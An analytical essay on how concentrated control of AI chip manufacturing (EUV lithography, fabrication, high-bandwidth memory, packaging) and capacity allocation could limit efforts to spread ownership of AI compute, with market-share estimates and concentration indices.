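# Control of Chip Manufacturing as a Limit on Spreading the Ownership of AI Compute

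## Why people want AI chips widely owned, and who owns them now

AI compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it consists of accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia and the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) that Google designs for itself. *Compute and Antitrust* (Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua, Verfassungsblog, 2022) notes that compute is physical, unlike talent and data, the other main inputs to AI. Regulators can count accelerators and find the large buildings that house them. Regulators can also order an owner to share or sell accelerators more easily than they could transfer an engineer's skill.

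Some people hope that if many independent parties own AI chips, no ruler or company can monopolise the power that AI gives. But only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced machines for printing chip patterns, and a handful of firms control most of the later manufacturing steps. Those who control manufacturing and decide which buyers get the chips might prevent ownership from spreading widely, or reverse the spread if it happens.

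AI chips differ greatly in computing power, so simply counting them is misleading. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, converts chip counts into H100-equivalents. According to its *AI Chip Owners*, it divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures rated speed, so two fleets with the same figure may perform differently on real work.

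### The case for wide ownership

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might use AI to seize power, argues that AI could remove this check on unlawful orders. Once AI systems can do those people's work, a leader could replace them with systems loyal to that leader alone.

Wide ownership of AI chips could restore part of that check, because an AI workforce has to run on them. A ruler needs only one company's obedience if that company owns nearly all the chips, but if a hundred thousand parties own them, some of them abroad, the ruler has to persuade, buy out or expropriate a great many owners, each of whom can decline.

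Owners could also run the models they choose. Gretzinger argues this point forcefully in *The Chip, Not the Code*, while doubting much of the rest of the case for wide ownership. A model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up, are a file that anyone can copy. If thousands of participants in every jurisdiction hold copies and jointly serve the model to users, a government can't shut it down by seizing one server or coercing one operator, and the network keeps running when some members drop out. This works today for models whose developers have published the weights.

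Wide ownership of AI chips would matter for the balance of power. Forethought argues that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had the AI capabilities useful for a takeover, because others could keep the group in check. However, Forethought's recommendations are mostly about access to AI systems, not ownership of chips. The closest it comes to recommending wider chip ownership is suggesting support for frontier AI development and the compute supply chain in several countries.

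In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make an economic version of the argument. States and companies invest in people partly because they need people's work, and AI that replaces that work weakens the reason to invest. Drago and Laine therefore want technology that keeps people productive for as long as possible, so that many of them own part of the AI economy by the time their labour loses its value. They cite the personal computer as a precedent and argue that, without it, computing would have kept helping large companies and bureaucracies consolidate power.

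The personal computer may not be a good precedent. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) points out that computers became smaller and more distributed after the 1970s, whereas AI systems are growing and moving into ever larger data centres because more compute, data and power have so far made them more capable. A household that bought a personal computer in 1985 got a smaller machine that was good enough for its purposes. Whether a single AI accelerator would also be good enough depends on how much of an AI system's capability comes from its size.

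Supporters of dispersal also attach conditions to it. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves and that spread power instead of concentrating it. He calls this programme d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin (2025) warns in *d/acc* that decentralisation without the defensive part leaves a constant risk of catastrophe wherever attack is easier than defence. It could also let someone pose as a protector and stay in power permanently. For similar reasons, Forethought would give the most dangerous capabilities to several trusted bodies and not to the public.

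### Households, firms, cooperatives and states

The proposals differ in who would own the chips, and one of the best known would not give anyone ownership of them. In May 2024 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wondered on a podcast whether "universal basic compute" might replace universal basic income. Everybody would get a slice of the compute of GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, to use, resell or donate to cancer research. According to TechSpot, Altman gave no further detail. Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* quotes him as adding, "You own like part of the productivity." Such a slice is a claim on machines in someone else's data centre, and the operator could still switch them off.

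Drago and Laine go further and hope for "a GPU in every home", much as computers, once unaffordable, became nearly universal as phones. They concede that capable GPUs are still very expensive and that providers run language models cheaply by pooling requests from many users. A chip at home would sit idle for most of the day, so its owner would pay more for each answer than a data centre does. Buterin has also favoured open models on consumer hardware as a counter to monopoly, according to CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin says Sam Altman should not get $7 trillion funding*.

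Drago and Laine want firms, universities and other mid-sized bodies to have better tools for setting up their own clusters. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars, and describes the universities behind many of the field's breakthroughs as essentially shut out of compute on that scale. The Liberman brothers (2026), founders of a network called Gonka, propose linking many small owners through an open system to which anyone can contribute GPUs. They argue that it need not beat the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, because it would make them "optional". The brothers have a commercial interest in the idea, and they designed Gonka to run finished models, so it would not change who can train new ones.

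Cooperatives would pool their members' money and demand for computing, so a cooperative can keep its chips busier than a household can. *AI as commons*, an essay in Internet Policy Review, calls for lasting funding for shared computing cooperatives and for laws that recognise community ownership. But a cooperative has to govern itself, and Gretzinger observes that organisations with scattered co-owners have tended either to reach no decisions or to fall under the control of a small, motivated minority.

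If several states each owned a national fleet of AI chips, that might keep a foreign ruler from gaining a monopoly, but it would do little against a ruler at home who controls the national fleet. Spreading ownership among citizens is meant to address that second danger.

### Owning chips and getting new ones

All of these plans assume that the owners can keep obtaining chips. The plans would spread ownership of the chips in use (the stock), but a few firms and governments control the supply of new ones (the flow). *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a forum post answering Buterin, calls this pattern "centralised production decentralised consumption" and gives the example of solar panels, which small groups can trade and use but only a large group can manufacture. The AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023) had already described compute as monopolised at key points in its supply chain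 and scarce enough to affect even the biggest AI firms.

When the world's stock of compute is growing quickly, a group's share of it depends heavily on how many of the new chips the group gets. Suppose that small owners hold 10 of the world's 100 units of compute and that the total doubles in a year. To keep their 10% share, they need 10% of the new chips. If they get none, their share falls to 5%, even though they still own all their machines. If they get half, which is far more than any group of small buyers gets today, they end the year with 60 of 200 units, or 30%.

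A law can protect ownership of existing chips without affecting the supply of new ones. Montana's "Right to Compute Act", which the governor signed on 16 April 2025, was the first such law in a US state, according to the title of MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), government restrictions on privately owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The provision restricts the government but does not require manufacturers to sell chips to anyone.

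Those who control the supply of new chips might starve dispersed owners by denying them those chips, throttle them, or outbuild them. In 2025, official exports of Nvidia chips to China paused after the US government tightened its controls on the H20, a model Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. Chinese companies kept the chips they had but lost a source of new ones. The cut-off was partial, however. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei then overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed.

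Buterin has proposed a way to throttle AI chips that people already own, as an emergency brake on dangerous AI. Each industrial-scale chip would contain a component that lets it run only if it receives weekly signatures from three major international bodies. Those bodies could cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two by withholding their signatures. Buterin would exempt consumer hardware and make each set of signatures valid for every device, so that nobody could stop one owner's chips and spare another's. Without that safeguard, the component's operators could limit each owner separately.

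A company outbuilds other chip owners when it adds new chips much faster than they can. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI could use 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A university consortium with 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 would have matched OpenAI, but two years later, with every chip still working, it would have had about a seventeenth as much. Buying some chips each year would not have kept the consortium level unless its compute grew as fast as OpenAI's. If one party quadruples its compute annually and another doubles it, the ratio between them doubles every year. Buterin made a related point about AI systems in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that the ratios of power stay fixed if all grow exponentially, but that a small lead widens if growth itself speeds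 up.

How much falling behind matters depends on what the owner wants the chips for. Buterin expects that a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. That helps someone who wants a private assistant that no company can withdraw more than it helps people trying to resist a ruler whose AI is five years ahead of theirs. Forethought lists buying more chips among the ways a leading AI project could make a temporary advantage last.

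### Present ownership

Ownership of AI compute is highly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. For their share to rise that much, the five must have acquired more than 71% of the compute added in between, leaving less than 29% for all other owners.

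Google alone held the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, mostly in its own TPUs. This was roughly a quarter of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 20 million. Everyone outside the five hyperscalers together held slightly under 6 million, not much more than Google. Chinese companies held just over 5% of the total, a share that had fallen over time. Owners that were neither hyperscalers nor Chinese companies held about 24%, and they included sizeable companies such as the cloud provider CoreWeave and Elon Musk's xAI. If a million households each owned an H100, they would together hold about 5% of the world's stock and a fifth as much as Google.

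Epoch AI builds these estimates from company disclosures, analysts' figures and media reports. They do not cover every chip, and the Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI judges it unlikely that China has smuggled in the millions of chips needed to significantly close the gap with the American hyperscalers. The estimates would have to be very wrong for chip ownership to be widely dispersed.

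The companies that use AI chips don't always own them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most powerful AI developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that five leading developers used in December 2025.

| Developer | Compute used, in millions of H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Main source of the compute |
|---|---|---|
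| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Rented, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Rented, chiefly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Parent company, with some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Mostly its own |

OpenAI probably used more compute than any other developer on this list, but it depended on contracts with the companies that owned the machines. This arrangement is changing a little. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026, and SpaceX, which absorbed xAI, has begun renting capacity to Anthropic and Google. *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, another forum post, separates concentration in developing AI, in providing AI services and in deciding what the systems do. If many firms offer a service but all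 run it on rented machines, counting the providers would overstate how many could keep operating if the machines' owners refused to rent to them.

Nobody has yet spread compute widely among small owners, so there is no direct evidence of how suppliers might deny them chips, throttle them or outbuild them. The evidence has to come from today's weaker buyers: Chinese companies under export controls, developers that rent compute, smaller cloud firms and universities. Most of these are far richer and better organised than a household or a cooperative, so where they fail to get chips, smaller buyers would probably fail too. The comparison is less reliable for Chinese companies, because the US government restricts those sales for national security reasons. It might have no such motive against scattered owners at home, or might not think them worth restricting.

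## How an AI chip is made and who controls each step

Suppliers can restrict dispersed owners only at a chokepoint, a production step that one or a few companies control and buyers cannot avoid. Nvidia's B200, a data-centre accelerator announced in 2024, depends on several chokepoints. Nvidia designs the chip. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses ASML's machines to make the computing dies, the bare pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. A memory company in South Korea or the United States supplies the fast memory, and TSMC joins the memory and dies into one package. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the production cost at roughly $6,400 a chip and Nvidia's gross margin at about 80%, which implies a selling price of around $32,000.

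### Design

A chip's design sets where its billions of transistors sit and how wires connect them. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* reports that designing a chip takes thousands of engineers, years of research and hundreds of millions of dollars. The engineers use electronic design automation software to lay out the circuits, simulate them and check them for faults. They also license ready-made circuits, such as the one that connects a chip to a USB port. The finished layout goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other firms.

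Three firms hold 74% of the market for chip design software, according to the economist Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*. Each foundry issues a kit describing what its manufacturing process can produce, and the software firms build their tools around those kits, so a customer cannot simply send a design made for one foundry to another. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that customers need two to three years to learn to design a complex chip for a new process, then one or two more to qualify it and reach volume production (Tom's Hardware).

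Design is still the step most open to newcomers, because a designer can hire a foundry instead of building a fab (a chip factory). Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all design accelerators for their own data centres. Several start-ups have tried to sell specialised AI chips, but the OECD finds that none has won a significant share of the market. One obstacle is CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs, which has in effect become the industry standard. A company with a good rival chip also has to give programmers a reason to leave CUDA.

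Akimitsu attributes about 86% of AI accelerators to Nvidia, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that Google's fleet, mostly TPUs, made up about a quarter of the world's AI compute. The 86% probably covers chips offered for sale and leaves out many that companies design for themselves. Either way, a cooperative that could afford to commission its own accelerator would no longer depend on Nvidia, but it would still need another company to manufacture the chip.

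### Lithography and fabrication

Fabrication starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. Machines coat the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects the pattern of one layer onto the coating. Other machines then wash away part of the resist and either etch the material it uncovers or deposit new material there. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times to build the transistors and the wiring above them.

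The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of that used by the previous generation of machines. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machines must operate in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. Only ASML sells these machines. Nikon and Canon, the two other major makers of lithography equipment, have no working EUV machine, and the OECD judges their existing equipment too imprecise for AI accelerators.

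A newcomer would need to match ASML's suppliers as well as its know-how. ASML relies on a vast network of suppliers and owns all or part of some of the most important. It bought a maker of light sources and took a 24.9% stake in the subsidiary of Carl Zeiss, the German optics firm, that makes its optical parts. A rival would have to develop its own light sources and mirrors or persuade ASML's partners to supply it.

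TSMC uses ASML's machines to make most of the world's leading-edge logic, the computing chips made with the most advanced processes. The OECD cites 2024 estimates that TSMC held over 60% of all foundry contracts and 90% of those for the most advanced chips. In the same year, TSMC's management said that 99% of the world's AI accelerators used its technologies. Samsung and Intel also run advanced fabs, but few accelerator designers have chosen them.

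A fab's output from its machines depends on its yield, the share of dies that work. Each B200 accelerator needs two dies of about 800 square millimetres. Epoch AI estimates that a wafer costs $17,000 and that the yield is between 40% and 70%, most likely 60%. A wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres but fits only about 65 of these dies, because rectangles waste space at its round edge. At a 60% yield, the wafer gives 39 good dies, enough for 19 accelerators, and the two dies in each one cost around $870. At a 40% yield, it gives enough for only 13 accelerators.

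Engineers raise the yield by making many wafers and tracing the causes of the defects, so a company that bought the same machines as TSMC could still get a third fewer accelerators from each wafer. A newcomer needs customers to gain this experience, but has trouble attracting them without it.

Fabs are also very expensive. Focus Taiwan reports that TSMC is investing $65 billion in three fabs in Arizona, or nearly $22 billion each. For 2026, TSMC planned capital spending of $52 billion to $56 billion, about 70% of it on advanced fabs and their equipment. Only a few companies and governments could match that, and Wei argues that money alone does not make a foundry competitive.

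Building a fab takes years even for a company that has the money. *TSMC to Elon Musk* (Nenni, 2026) quotes Wei as telling investors that construction takes two to three years and that reaching full production takes one or two more. At that pace, a company that broke ground in December 2026 with a working manufacturing process already in hand would reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031. Wei was answering questions about Elon Musk's plan for a fab and had an interest in making entry sound hard, but TSMC's own schedule supports the point. It had finished constructing its second Arizona fab by April 2026 but did not expect volume production there until the second half of 2027.

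### High-bandwidth memory

An accelerator can do arithmetic much faster than ordinary memory can supply it with numbers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) narrows the gap. Its makers stack several dies of DRAM, a computer's working memory, and connect them with vertical wires through the silicon. The stack sits right beside the computing dies. A B200 holds 192 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 80 in an H100.

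Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make essentially all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). All three design and manufacture their own chips. In the fourth quarter of 2025, SK Hynix took 57% of HBM revenue, Samsung 22% and Micron 21%, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026).

A company can be good at DRAM and still have no place in the HBM market. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT raised its share of DRAM revenue from 4% to 10% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, yet Counterpoint's HBM figures for that quarter include only the three established suppliers. Each new generation of HBM also has to pass customers' tests, and even experienced suppliers can have trouble passing them. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports an analysis by the research firm TrendForce that SK Hynix had trouble with the data signals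 in HBM4, the newest generation. The problem delayed customers' approval, and SK Hynix shifted part of its capacity to ordinary DRAM.

Samsung gained from the delay. The investment firm Bernstein used South Korean export statistics to estimate that Samsung earned $8.7 billion from HBM in the third quarter of 2026 and SK Hynix $7.6 billion. If that is right, Samsung has become the largest supplier, but small buyers still have only the same three suppliers to choose from.

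Counterpoint expects most major new memory fabs to begin production only in 2028, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report. Memory makers also use EUV machines, so ASML has some control over the supply of both memory and computing dies.

### Packaging and testing

The computing dies and the memory arrive at the packaging plant as separate pieces of silicon. TSMC joins them using a method called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), which places them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them for a modern AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Akimitsu puts TSMC's share of this advanced packaging at 90%.

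Customers have a strong reason to stay with an experienced packager, because the dies and memory in a package are lost if it fails its final test. A B200 contains about $870 of computing dies and $2,880 of HBM (at Epoch AI's central price of $15 a gigabyte), so each failure destroys roughly $3,750 of parts. Epoch AI assumes that between 65% and 95% of packages work. At 80%, the middle of that range, failures add about $940 to the cost of each working chip.

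A newcomer whose packages failed twice as often would have a yield of 60%, and failures would then add $2,500 to the cost of each working chip. The difference of about $1,560 is more than the $1,100 that packaging a B200 costs, so Nvidia would lose money by switching even if the newcomer packaged the chips for free.

Testing is less exclusive. Specialist companies such as ASE and Amkor have long packaged and tested chips for other firms, although the OECD notes that TSMC, Samsung and Intel now do more of this work themselves for advanced chips. After a package passes its tests, the manufacturer mounts it on a board with its power supply, ready to go into a server.

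A stoppage at one of these steps would affect buyers quickly, and building a replacement factory would take years. To match chip sales with the parts used in them, Epoch AI assumes that the computing dies precede a chip's sale by about 12 weeks, and the memory and packaging by about eight. On that assumption, accelerator sales would begin to fall about two months after a memory company stopped deliveries, unless the designer had a stockpile.

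### How concentrated each step is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). If the firms in a market have shares s₁, s₂ and so on, written as fractions of the whole, then

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + …).

The index is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, with each share in percent. For HBM at the end of 2025 it was 57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so SK Hynix, with 57% of the revenue, contributes 78% of the index. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration, in this case 2.4. US competition agencies treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

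Akimitsu calculated or collected the index for many of the markets that AI depends on. The table gives each value as of July 2026, along with the number of equal-sized participants that would produce it.

| Market | Leading share | HHI | Equal-sized participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19%, top firm | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63%, top three firms | 1,410 | 7.1 |
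| Chip design software | 74%, top three firms | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| HBM | 57%, SK Hynix | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90%, TSMC | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99%, China | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| EUV lithography machines | 100%, ASML | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

Akimitsu concludes that market concentration rises steeply from AI services towards the physical inputs, while public debate and regulators focus on the services. Leading-edge fabrication fits this pattern, although Akimitsu gives no index for it. If TSMC has 90% of the contracts for the most advanced chips, that share alone adds 8,100 points (90 squared) to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration.

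Some of the rows measure different things. The cloud figure uses revenue from cloud services, so it leaves out chips that companies run for their own purposes and understates how concentrated chip ownership is. The gallium figure treats China as a single producer, which makes sense for studying a government's export policy but not competition between companies. The packaging figure counts only TSMC's 90% share, but this hardly matters, because the index would rise only from 8,100 to 8,200 even if one other company held the remaining 10%.

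HBM also shows how quickly an index can go out of date. By the second quarter of 2026, the three suppliers' rounded shares were 50%, 33% and 18%, which gives an index of 3,913. Samsung's estimated move into first place came after that.

### Concentration and power

A high index does not prove that a supplier can dictate terms. Akimitsu acknowledges that a firm with a large share may be unable to raise its price if others can enter easily or its customers are powerful. A firm may also have grown large because it was better than its rivals. But Akimitsu argues that a high figure reflects a real bottleneck, because the market in each row is a single physical step with few or no substitutes. The evidence on entry supports this for EUV machines, advanced fabrication and packaging, where even rich and experienced companies have struggled to enter.

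The index also doesn't measure shortages, which can matter more than market shares. Counterpoint's figures for the whole DRAM market give an HHI of about 3,110 in the second quarter of 2025 and about 2,750 a year later, so by this measure the market had become more competitive. Over the same year the market's revenue rose by 385%. In the following quarter, Counterpoint attributed the boom mainly to higher prices, since the quantity of memory shipped was up only about 4%. Buyers had slightly more choice of supplier but were in a far weaker position, because all the suppliers were short of memory at once.

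CoWoS packaging was the main bottleneck for AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its capacity, which eased the shortage and shifted the constraint to HBM. No significant new competitor emerged, and TSMC kept essentially the whole CoWoS market. A small buyer's chances of getting chips can therefore improve or worsen a great deal while the index barely changes.

A low figure in one row also does not make up for a high one in another. An accelerator needs a design, computing dies, memory and packaging, and production stops if any one of them is missing. A company that cannot get its chips packaged is not helped by having five equally good suppliers of design software.

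### The suppliers behind the suppliers

Each of the dominant firms depends on others. TSMC needs ASML, which needs Zeiss. Fabs also need photoresist, most of which comes from Japanese chemical companies, and silicon wafers, 90% of which come from five companies. Five firms have about 70% of the market for wafer-fabrication equipment, which includes the machines that deposit and etch material. These markets look less concentrated than EUV lithography, but a fab may depend on one supplier for a chemical or machine that it has tuned its process around.

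Further back in the supply chain, mineral production is concentrated by country. China produces 87% of the world's silicon metal, the raw material for wafers, 79% of its tungsten, and about 99% of its primary low-purity gallium. The computing dies and HBM are made mainly of silicon. Manufacturers use gallium mostly in other semiconductors, including some power chips and the lasers in optical links, so a gallium shortage would affect a data centre mainly through that equipment.

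China dominates gallium production, though not because of unusual geology. Gallium occurs in traces in bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and plants can recover it while they refine the ore. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium. Akimitsu notes that Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped production when cheaper Chinese material appeared. An investor restarting production would have to expect China to cut its price again, and would begin with less experience and higher costs.

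The Chinese government has already used this position. It required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply.

### Higher prices and missing parts

A supplier that controls a chokepoint can charge more or refuse to sell. How much a higher price hurts depends on how large a part of the product's cost the input makes up. Let C be the cost of making one unit of the product, p the price of the input and x the quantity of it that each unit needs. The input's cost share is then

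θ = px / C.

If an input's price p rises by 1% and the quantity used, x, stays the same, the total cost C rises by 1% of px, or θ%, where θ is the input's share of the cost. For example, if an input accounts for half the cost, a 1% rise in its price raises the total by 0.5%. In derivative form, ∂ln C / ∂ln p = θ. For small price changes, this holds even if the manufacturer can use a little less of the input.

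Gallium's share of a product's cost, θ, is close to zero. If that share were a thousandth, for example, a tenfold rise in gallium's price would make the product only 0.9% more expensive, and few buyers would notice. But a manufacturer that could get no gallium and had no substitute could not make the product at all. Akimitsu argues that the mineral inputs to AI hardware threaten the industry through loss of supply rather than higher prices.

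HBM is the largest component cost of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that across the chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, memory rose from 52% of component costs in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025, when packaging accounted for 15% and the computing dies for 13%. The 63% figure has considerable uncertainty, and memory's share could be anywhere from 54% to 73% if every component's cost were at the extreme of its range. Even at 54%, a 10% rise in the price of HBM would raise component costs by more than 5%.

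Prices have been rising faster than that. TrendForce forecast that contract prices for DRAM, including HBM, would rise 15% to 20% in the fourth quarter of 2026 (박, 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*). If HBM alone rose by that much and memory still made up 63% of the cost, an accelerator's components would cost 9% to 13% more in a single quarter.

The buyer's price need not rise by the same percentage, because component costs are only part of it. The HBM in a B200 costs about $2,900, which is 45% of the production cost but only 9% of the estimated selling price of $32,000. If the price of HBM doubled and Nvidia passed on only the extra $2,900, the chip would cost buyers 9% more. If Nvidia kept its 80% margin, the price would rise by 45%, to about $46,500. The effect of expensive memory on a small owner therefore depends partly on how Nvidia adjusts its price.

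The buyer of a complete machine also pays for ordinary memory. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks contain 1.5 terabytes of DRAM for each central processor, according to Counterpoint's figures in 凤凰网. At the average price Counterpoint reports for the third quarter of 2026, $1.90 a gigabit, the memory for each processor costs about $23,000. Epoch AI's estimates of component costs leave out this memory and the networking and cooling that an accelerator needs.

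Margins can also build up along a chain of dominant firms. Akimitsu cites the economist Joseph Spengler's 1950 result that a series of monopolists, each selling to the next, produces less and charges more than a single company that owns the whole chain. Suppose that buyers would take 100 − P chips at a price of P and that making chips costs nothing. A single monopolist would earn most by charging 50 and selling 50 chips. If instead one monopolist makes an essential part and sells it to another, which sells the chips, the first earns most by charging 50 for the part, and the second then charges 75 and sells only 25 chips. Real suppliers can avoid some of this loss by agreeing on quantities as well as prices in their contracts.

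The dominant firms have different kinds of leverage, depending on their share of an accelerator's cost. ASML is the only seller of EUV machines, but the cost of those machines is spread over many wafers, and the computing dies made from those wafers are only 13% of an accelerator's component cost. ASML could therefore raise its prices substantially without making accelerators much more expensive, but if it refused to sell machines to a new fab, that fab could not make leading-edge chips. HBM has three suppliers and a much lower concentration index, but its price affects the cost of an accelerator far more than the price of EUV machines does.

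The two kinds of leverage pose different risks to dispersed owners. A general rise in the price of memory affects every buyer, although a household or cooperative has less money to absorb it than Google does. A supplier that refuses to sell, however, can single out one buyer and keep serving the rest.

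## How scarce chipmaking capacity is divided among buyers

When demand exceeds what a supplier can make, the supplier must decide which buyers get less than they want. It can raise the price until enough buyers drop out, or it can favour those who ordered first, paid a deposit or committed to buying for several years. The industry calls this allocation, and it happens twice for AI accelerators. TSMC and the memory makers divide their capacity among chip designers, and the designers then divide the finished chips among the buyers who will own them. Households and cooperatives can take part only in the second allocation, after the first has fixed the number of chips available.

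### Booking capacity years ahead

Customers usually begin discussing advanced capacity with TSMC two to three years before production, and some pay in advance to secure it, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study of the chip shortage by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. TSMC needs the notice because it has to develop a process and a product, prepare the capacity and reach high volume, which Wei said takes more than five years in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The company therefore plans its capacity with its customers and with its customers' customers, who are mostly cloud companies.

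TSMC also checks what cloud companies tell it. By October 2026 it was sending its own teams to inspect building progress and power supply at American data centres, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). It also reviews the cloud companies' finances, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026). These checks make commercial sense because buyers who expect to get only part of an order have a reason to ask for more than they need. But TSMC does not plan for a cooperative that hopes to buy chips in 2029 unless a designer or cloud company includes the cooperative's demand in a forecast.

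A reservation usually covers capacity rather than a specific product, so a designer can decide much later which chips to make with it. Nvidia reported $50.3 billion of commitments for production, supply and capacity in October 2025. By the following April the figure was almost $100 billion, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Jensen Huang*, an interview with Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's expected output. Earlier bookings by one buyer can leave too little capacity for another, even for Google, the largest owner of AI compute. Google reportedly received less packaging capacity than it had requested through Broadcom, which helps design its TPUs.

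Huang told Patel that some of Nvidia's hold on its suppliers does not come from contracts. Suppliers expand because Huang tells their chief executives how large the market will be and they trust Nvidia to sell what they make. Huang said Nvidia has bought from TSMC for almost 30 years without a legal contract, and that the two companies settle matters by "rough justice". A new buyer would lack that history even if it paid a deposit.

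Memory makers used to agree volumes and prices with their HBM customers six to 12 months ahead. They are now moving much of their output into long-term agreements, which are multi-year contracts that fix the volume, the pricing method and the size of the buyer's deposit. The Korea Daily's *memory semiconductor LTA* (2026) reports that SK Hynix has signed 14 clients, typically for five years, at prices that follow the market within an agreed range. Samsung had five such agreements in July, all with large data-centre customers, according to Wang's *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* (2026). By the end of October, Samsung had ten and was negotiating ten more.

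These contracts already cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Counting deals still under negotiation, its DRAM and HBM are nearly sold out through 2029. Samsung is close to its goal of committing 60% to 70% of its capacity by 2030, and *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) gives the same upper figure for memory makers generally. According to Epoch AI, some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines, and they could then ask for first claim on what those lines make.

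Long-term contracts also make supply less certain for everyone who has none. Let c be the share of output under contract and d the share of output that the supplier unexpectedly loses, for example because of a factory accident. If the supplier honours its contracts in full, the buyers without contracts lose this share of their supply:

d / (1 − c).

If 70% of output is committed under contract, a 10% loss of production removes a third of what the other buyers were getting. Suppose buyers cut their purchases by roughly 0.5% for each 1% rise in price. If everyone bought on the open market, the price would have to rise by 23% to cut demand by 10%. If only the buyers of the uncommitted 30% adjust, the price they pay has to rise by 125%. A contract that follows the market price, or that lets the supplier deliver less in an emergency, would shift some of this burden to the buyers with contracts,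 but they would still be better protected than the others.

### How Nvidia chooses among its customers

Nvidia decides which buyers receive the chips made with the capacity it has booked. Huang told Patel that Nvidia works out a forecast with each customer, takes a purchase order, and fills orders in the sequence they arrive, though it may serve a later customer first if the earlier one's data centre is not ready. He said that Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder and does not raise a price it has quoted, and that anyone can order a single rack or even one graphics card.

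Huang had made the same claim more briefly in February 2024, telling investors "We allocate fairly" (Robison 2024, in Fortune). In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, calls Huang's explanation seemingly disingenuous but offers no evidence that Nvidia uses a different method. Patel had suggested that Nvidia steers chips towards smaller cloud companies for its own reasons, which Huang denied. Nvidia does not publish its queue, so outsiders cannot check who is right.

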